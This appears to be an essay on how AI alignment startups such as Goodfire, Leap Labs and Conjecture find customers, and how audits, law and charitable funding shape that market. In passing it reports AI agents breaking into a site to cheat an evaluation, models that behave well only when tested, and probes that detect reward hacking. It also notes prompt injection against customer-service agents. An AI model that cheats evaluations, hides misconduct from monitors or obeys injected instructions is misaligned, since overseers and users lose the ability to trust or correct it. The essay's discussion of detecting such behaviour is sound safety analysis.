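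Goodfire supplies Silico "as is", without any warranty that it will achieve a particular result. It generally limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous year, which would be $12,000 for a customer with one user. These terms are normal for software, but they leave most of the risk with a customer that relies on Silico to find a dangerous fault in its model.

### Goodfire and OpenAI in late 2026

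Goodfire's recent research has moved closer to the problems the largest AI developers face. In September 2026, Ai2, a non-profit that publishes its models' training data, described how Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the benefits of the training. The same month, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reported an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by cheating. Probes can detect the signal while the model runs.

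That post opened with an incident from July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had an obvious use for such a detector. It had already been talking to Goodfire that summer about its security breaches and exploring the acquisition described earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it would be "more valuable otherwise", which could mean that it expected to do more good on its own or to be worth more.

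Goodfire and OpenAI signed a smaller agreement on 16 November. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes this as an assessment, alongside those by Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, but Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, while Apollo will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting the help.

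He seems right about the form of the work. Someone who wants an outside check on OpenAI should probably give more weight to the other three assessors, because OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire, and Goodfire might want to sell OpenAI more services. OpenAI has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for all four assessors. Still, the work could be more useful for alignment than a public report, because if the probes find a bad goal halfway through training, the people reading the results can stop the run.

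It is less clear how much Goodfire still wants to sell software. In September its website menu listed prices and pages on Silico for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. When *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) appeared on the site in November, the menu listed only language models and life sciences, with an invitation to "Talk to our team". Goodfire may prefer large projects again, or it may just have redesigned the site.

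The paper, a companion to Cammarata's work on readable neurons, would have been awkward for a company still selling Ember's SAE features. Selling projects also avoids this problem, because a client who wants to know why a model fails doesn't mind which technique is used to find out.

### Synth Labs, Leap Labs and Conjecture

Synth Labs launched in February 2024 to help companies make AI models do what the companies intend. The researchers Louis Castricato and Nathan Lile founded it with Francis deSouza, a former chief executive of the gene-sequencing company Illumina. An early research project with the non-profit EleutherAI dealt with the "pink elephant problem". If a business tells its chatbot never to discuss a rival, naming the rival in the instructions can make the chatbot more likely to mention it.

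The researchers produced conversations in which a model broke such a rule, had a model rewrite the bad answers, and trained the chatbot to prefer the rewritten versions. A small Llama 2 model trained this way did about as well as GPT-4 on their test. That was a good result for companies that wanted to run their own model, but others could pay to use GPT-4. Synth Labs later worked on mathematical reasoning, and in February 2025 it released more than 250,000 free maths problems for training models.

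Jessica Rumbelow started Leap Labs in 2023, soon after she and Matthew Watkins found "glitch tokens", strings of text that made language models behave strangely. Leap wanted to build interpretability tools that would work on any model. Its first tool, for developers of image classifiers, generated the picture that a classifier would score highest for a category. If the picture for "wolf" was mostly snow, the developer would know the classifier had learned the wrong thing.

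Leap later turned to scientific data. By July 2025 it had built the Discovery Engine, which trains a model on a scientist's dataset and then uses interpretability to extract the patterns the model has found. Leap tested it against five published studies in fields including medicine and materials science, and reported that it predicted at least as well as the original models in each case. The buyer was now a scientist rather than an AI developer, and might not care about the model once it had revealed a pattern. Goodfire's work with Prima Mente has a similar purpose but starts with a large model that someone else has already trained.

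Conjecture changed direction the most. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in London in 2022 to do alignment research. That December, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues published an early demonstration that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could separate the concepts mixed together in a network's activations. Goodfire sold this technique through Ember two years later, and Sharkey eventually joined the company.

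Conjecture's first product, Verbalize, was a speech-to-text tool released in 2023, unrelated to alignment. It had to compete with Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI had made free to download. Profits from a transcription tool can fund alignment research, but a company learns little about alignment by selling one.

In early 2023 Leahy and Alfour proposed "cognitive emulation", which meant building AI from parts that have known limits and reason in steps a person can follow, instead of relying on one powerful model that nobody understands. By December 2024 Conjecture was calling its approach "cognitive software" and planning tools that would let developers write such steps as programs. These tools were much closer to the company's original purpose than transcription was.

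For none of these three companies does the evidence reach late 2026:

| Company | First idea | Product | Intended buyer | Last dated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth Labs | Training models to follow a company's rules | Alignment software, some of it to be open source | Companies that run AI models | February 2025: free maths dataset |
| Leap Labs | Interpretability tools for any model | Image-classifier tool, then the Discovery Engine | AI developers, then scientists | July 2025: Discovery Engine tests |
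| Conjecture | Alignment research, including interpretability | Verbalize, then tools for cognitive software | People with recordings, then software developers | December 2024: plan for cognitive software |

### What Goodfire had that the others lacked

Goodfire has not published its revenue, so outsiders can judge its growth only by its investors, partners and staff. It may still be spending far more than it earns. Any account of its growth should explain why so many investors and clients chose it over companies with similar ideas.

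Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can't be the whole explanation. Conjecture had them two years before Ember was released, and Tilde released its SAE system, Sieve, one week before Ember.

Tilde is also the best comparison for funding. It reportedly raised $8 million in its seed round, compared with Goodfire's $7 million, so Goodfire's early lead probably did not come from a larger budget, though Tilde may have received its money later. Four months after Ember's launch, Goodfire raised $50 million, which helped from then on because few startups could afford to collect activations from a trillion-parameter model or send researchers to work inside other organisations.

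That December, Tilde published a case study and code for one awkward problem, while Goodfire offered Ember, a service that any developer could immediately try on a 70-billion-parameter model. Goodfire could name three organisations already using Ember, and more than 200 researchers had used its tools at a hackathon the month before. Ember could be useful to Goodfire without earning much, because it showed potential clients such as hospitals and laboratories what the company's researchers could do.

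Goodfire's founders also had unusual records. Two came from a recruiting startup, and another had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. Neither business experience nor research talent seems to be enough alone, since Synth Labs had a former chief executive of a large public company and Conjecture had plenty of research talent. The combination may matter, but a handful of companies is too few to show it. The same people who impressed Goodfire's investors also decided to build Ember, so nobody can tell from this history whether a less experienced team with the same product would have done as well.

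Goodfire also benefited from timing. It was founded a month after Anthropic showed, in May 2024, that sparse autoencoders worked on a large commercial model, which nobody had done when Conjecture began. Evo 2 and similar models then created demand from scientific clients, who hardly existed in 2022. But Tilde started in the same year as Goodfire and had the same opportunity.

By 2026, talent and money each brought in more of the other. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. If OpenAI mainly wanted Cammarata and a few colleagues, much of Goodfire's value could leave with them. Sales of Silico would be better evidence of what the company itself is worth, because a customer who pays $1,000 a month and never speaks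 to a Goodfire researcher is paying for something the company would still have if the researchers left.

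## Who pays for alignment work

Anyone who might buy alignment work has cheaper options. They can give the job to their own engineers, download free software, or wait for the next model and hope it behaves better. A startup can charge only for work that these options don't cover, and that work is different for an AI lab, a bank and a biology institute.

### Leading AI labs

The labs with the most capable models need alignment research most, but they already employ teams to do it. Those teams can study unreleased models and see how each one was trained. An outside company usually gets less access and has to convince the teams that it knows something they don't. Goodfire managed this with OpenAI, but only after raising $207 million and hiring a researcher whose work particularly interested Sam Altman.

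Training environments are easier for a lab to buy, because a supplier can build one without seeing the lab's model. An environment is a simulation, such as a fake company's computer system, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Softmax could sell its games as training environments, though it has not named a lab that buys them. But labs also want environments that make models better at coding or office work, and a supplier short of revenue will probably build those if they sell better.

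A startup selling outside checks on AI labs would have to compete with organisations that don't need to make a profit, though such checks ought to be easy to sell because no lab can independently check itself. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has said it takes no funding from the leading labs. The US government also tests models before their release, under agreements with developers described in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to The Next Web, its testing centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often submit versions with the safeguards stripped back.

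The labs may also set up their own testing body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before deployment. Such a body could be a good customer for a startup's testing tools, or it could do the testing that the startup had hoped to sell.

AI labs fund some outside alignment research through grants. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support it. A lab can read the published results of such research without buying anything from the researchers.

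### Ordinary companies

Most companies that use AI want it to be reliable and secure. An airline might let an AI agent answer emails and issue refunds. The airline doesn't want a customer to talk the agent into refunding a flight that never existed, or a hidden instruction in an email to make the agent reveal other passengers' details.

General Analysis, a startup that helps companies deploy AI agents safely, gives some idea of this market's size. In April 2026 it raised a $10 million seed round led by Altos Ventures. Its co-founder Rez Havaei told Axios that the company aimed to reach $2 million in revenue within 12 to 18 months and then raise a Series A.

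Suppose a company thinks it has a 2 per cent chance each year of an AI failure that would cost it $5 million. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a product that halves the risk is worth up to $50,000 a year to the company. General Analysis would need 40 customers paying that much to reach its $2 million target, which would pay for six or seven employees at the $300,000 a year each assumed earlier.

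The target of $2 million in annual revenue is sensible for a young company but far below what its investors need. If buyers would pay ten times annual revenue for the company, it would be worth $20 million at that target. To match Goodfire's valuation, it would need $125 million a year, or 2,500 customers at $50,000 each. The target is a founder's forecast, so it shows what investors were willing to back in April 2026, not what customers have since paid.

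Companies that sell AI products may also pay because their own customers ask for proof of safety. Many software suppliers already buy SOC 2 examinations, in which an accountant reports on their security controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC that combines this examination with a certificate for AI agents. The agents are retested every quarter, so the provider can charge repeatedly. A certificate is easier to sell than a promise of safety because a supplier can show it to buyers to win contracts.

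Free software limits what startups can charge. An airline could use Aligned AI's free prompt screen, or write a rule that sends every refund above $200 to a person. Big AI developers also keep making their models harder to trick. A startup has to stay ahead of both, and its advantage is probably that it sees attacks on many customers instead of just one.

Security work of this kind can help with alignment, since a tool that detects an agent misusing its access today might also detect a more capable agent doing so on purpose. But the airline is paying to save money on refunds, and it will not pay extra for a tool that would still work against an agent trying to hide its actions.

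### Firms that have to explain decisions

Banks, insurers and hospitals sometimes have to justify a decision to an authority or to the person it affects. American lenders, for example, have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons. The EU AI Act gives people seriously affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

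These firms can often avoid the problem by using a simple scoring model. If they use a more complicated one, free software such as SHAP can estimate how much each input affected a score. Adebayo and his colleagues at Guide Labs have good evidence that explanations added afterwards can mislead. But a lender needs an explanation that its regulator will accept, and if the regulator accepts the one from free software, the lender gains little by paying for a more accurate one.

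Guide Labs would have a much better market if regulators tested explanations. They could ask a lender to change the factor it gave for a rejection and show that the decision changed too. A lender using free software to produce its explanations might fail that test, although a simple scoring model would pass easily. Neither Guide Labs nor any other company covered here has named a bank or insurer that pays it for explanations.

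### Scientific institutes

A scientific institute may pay to look inside a model because the model could have learned something nobody knows. The institute can also check the product with an experiment, which an airline or a bank can't easily do.

Suppose a model suggests 200 possible signs of a disease, and each costs $50,000 to test in a laboratory. If interpretability research narrows the list to 20 without discarding the real sign, it saves $9 million in testing. An institute could pay $1 million for the research and still save $8 million. But if the researchers discard the real sign, the institute spends $2 million on the research and the remaining tests without finding it.

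Institutes also have their own scientists, free tools for training sparse autoencoders, and university colleagues who will work for a share of the credit. Goodfire's work with the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic shows that institutes want this kind of help, but the published accounts don't include what either paid. Many institutes depend on donations and public grants, so some of what they pay a startup may come from the same sources as a charity's income.

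### Does the law create a market?

In 2022, Gorman told a sceptic that companies would want Aligned AI's work even if no regulation required it. Some such requirements now exist, and they mostly create work for auditors.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safeguards. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently, and a board committee should oversee the other three layers.

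That December, the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

An interpretability company would have more to sell for the monitoring than for the audit. The White House said the controls will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking do something like this. But a lab can also build its own probes or use a second model to flag suspicious output from the first, and the published commitments don't favour any of these methods.

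The auditor can also do a proper job without interpretability. It can check that the lab ran its monitor on every training run, plant bad behaviour to see whether the monitor catches it, and ask what staff did about past alarms. A lab that must be audited therefore doesn't have to buy interpretability, though it might look for better tools if it fails the audit.

Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, an outside auditor must report each year on the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy.

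A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that earns at least $500 million a year, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue. If a thorough audit costs more than that, the fine alone won't make a developer pay for one, and bad publicity probably matters more.

The EU AI Act, which regulators have been able to enforce against general-purpose models since August 2026, is less direct. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also document these tests and any alignment work. The Act allows them to do the testing themselves. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice are expected to bring in independent evaluators as well, with some exceptions.

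The Act has separate rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and lending. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists conformity assessments (checks that a system meets the law's requirements), technical documents, risk management and monitoring after a product goes on sale. A startup could help with all of these, but so could a consultancy or law firm.

| Requirement | Who it covers | What an outsider could sell | What the company can do itself |
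|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six US companies, voluntarily | The audit, and tools for monitoring alignment | All the monitoring |
| Illinois law | Large frontier developers | An annual audit from 2028 | Risk assessments and safeguards |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Their developers | Evaluations and attack testing | Nearly everything, including the tests |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Firms that supply or use them | Documents, explanations and monitoring | Most of the work, for many systems |

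Auditing the labs is a small market because very few companies train such models. If ten developers each paid $3 million a year, startups would have to share $30 million with established assessment firms such as Schellman, which Desai runs, and perhaps with contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. If auditors spent a tenth of their fees on interpretability tools, they would spend $3 million a year, and General Analysis alone hopes to earn $2 million.

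Auditors may well need new tools. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a model can recognise a test and behave well only during the test, an auditor may have to examine the model's internals. But Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, and a startup's new method is not yet generally accepted. Auditors may wait until researchers agree on how to use it, and by then free versions may exist.

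A startup that wants to be the auditor may have to limit what else it sells. Illinois bars auditors with certain conflicts of interest, and Desai points out that an evaluator's objectivity is in doubt if it helped to design the controls it is judging. A company that sells a lab its monitoring system probably can't also certify that the system works. It could audit one lab and sell tools to another, but with so few labs, it would lose a possible customer with each audit. Selling tools to the auditors would avoid most of these problems.

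Desai also complains that the White House accord doesn't say who may act as an auditor or what counts as independent. Schellman sells accredited audits, so it would gain from strict rules. Loose rules make it easier for a startup to win its first audit, but they also let a lab choose a cheap and lenient competitor.

States are starting to regulate AI auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California will set standards for auditors and allow only those on a state register to offer AI audits. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of them, thinks Virginia could attract new auditing companies. Registration might help a startup prove that it is competent, though larger firms will find the paperwork easier.

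A startup that raised two years of funding in mid-2026 would need to start raising again around the end of 2027, just before the first compulsory audits in Illinois. It would have to persuade investors by pointing to a law that had not yet produced any revenue.

### Charities as customers and investors

Some of the benefits of alignment go to people who will never buy anything from an alignment company. Charities exist partly to pay for such benefits, and they can do so by making grants, buying from companies, or investing in them.

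In June 2026, Austin Chen of Manifund, a non-profit that runs a donation platform, announced an incubator called *Surplus*. He saw "a $100B market waiting to be constructed" because he expected a great deal of charitable money to come from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and American charities can pay companies for services and own shares in them.

That figure may overstate the money available to alignment companies. If it is the total that donors might give, and charities spent 5 per cent of it a year, they would spend $5 billion a year across all the causes they support. Only part of that would go to alignment, and companies would get only some of the alignment money.

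Surplus, a small incubator, offered $100,000 in seed funding at a valuation cap of $2 million, which would normally give it at least 5 per cent of a company. With about ten founders, it would invest at most around $1 million in total. It suggested projects in three areas: software for better thinking and coordination, public websites, and services for the AI safety community. These might help AI go well, but few are alignment research.

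Selling to a charity may be little different from receiving a grant. If a charity buys a report that no one else wants, the company depends on a grantmaker's opinion, just as a non-profit would, and doesn't get the quick customer feedback that AE Studio hoped startups would get.

Carol argues in *Don't default to nonprofit* that a charity that relies on donations may go 3 to 12 months between fundraising cycles, and the grantmaker has to guess what other people will need. A customer knows whether the product helped and can stop paying at once. Manifund covers most of its costs with a 5 per cent fee on donations, so it earns more when donors find it useful. Similarly, if METR paid for a tool that helped it examine models, it would be an ordinary customer even though it is a charity.

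This reply works when the charity uses the product itself, but it is weaker when the charity pays on behalf of humanity, because the people meant to benefit can't cancel the purchase if the product doesn't help them. Carol accepts that a company without revenue just has to earn the trust of venture investors instead of grantmakers, and that investors may not share its mission.

In the comments on Carol's post, Chen suggested that charities should pay for results. They could offer large prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. Governments have used such promises to encourage vaccine development. Private investors would fund the companies in the meantime and bear the losses from any that failed.

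Suppose a charity promises $20 million to the first team whose alignment method passes an agreed test, and investors put $2 million into each of five teams. If no team passes, the charity pays nothing and the investors lose their $10 million. Giving the five teams the same amount in grants would have cost the charity $10 million whether or not one passed.

Investors as a group will take part only if they think the chance of success is above 50 per cent. If they are right, the charity pays more on average than it would have in grants, but it never pays for failure and doesn't have to choose the teams. That could be a good deal for a charity with plenty of money and few people to assess proposals, which is the situation Carol expects.

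Somebody still has to decide whether a method has passed. This is fairly easy for a vaccine, because researchers can count who falls ill in a trial, but much harder for a method meant to control AI systems that nobody has built yet. Chen admitted that charities would need skilled people to work out what had happened and how much it was worth. They would make that judgement at the end, when there is at least some evidence, instead of at the beginning. Prizes should therefore suit narrow problems best, such as detecting a planted bad goal in a test model.

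An employee of Longview, a group that advises donors, agreed that founders should consider starting companies but thought the argument was one-sided. If donors are about to have far more money, grants may become faster and easier to get, and it may be an unusually good time to start an ambitious non-profit. Carol replied that grantmakers may be holding back more because they fear funding bad projects than because they lack money. That is plausible, but a charity with the same fear would also hesitate to buy shares.

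Surplus has had this trouble itself. Chen said its fundraising had stalled for weeks or months while each potential donor asked why another wasn't paying. Until charities start acting as customers, a company founded to avoid relying on grantmakers may still need to persuade them first.

### The UK's Alignment Project

Governments can support alignment startups in much the same way. The UK's Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from public bodies, companies and charities. More funders later brought this to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project received more than 800 applications and awarded 60 grants, averaging around £450,000 each.

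The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, free computing, expert advice and "investment from private funders to accelerate commercial alignment solutions". This would suit a startup well. The largest grant was worth more than Aligned AI's whole angel round, and founders don't have to give up shares for a grant. Private investors might also trust a company more once government experts had examined its research plan.

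Neither page says whether any grantee has received private investment. The three projects the institute chose to describe come from a non-profit and university researchers. In one, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are developing an optimizer whose results are easier to predict, so that developers can steer training towards safer models. This is close to Tilde's field, and if they publish a good method, Tilde will have to compete with a free alternative.

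A startup also can't rely on a fund like this from year to year. When the institute announced the grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. According to the project's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.
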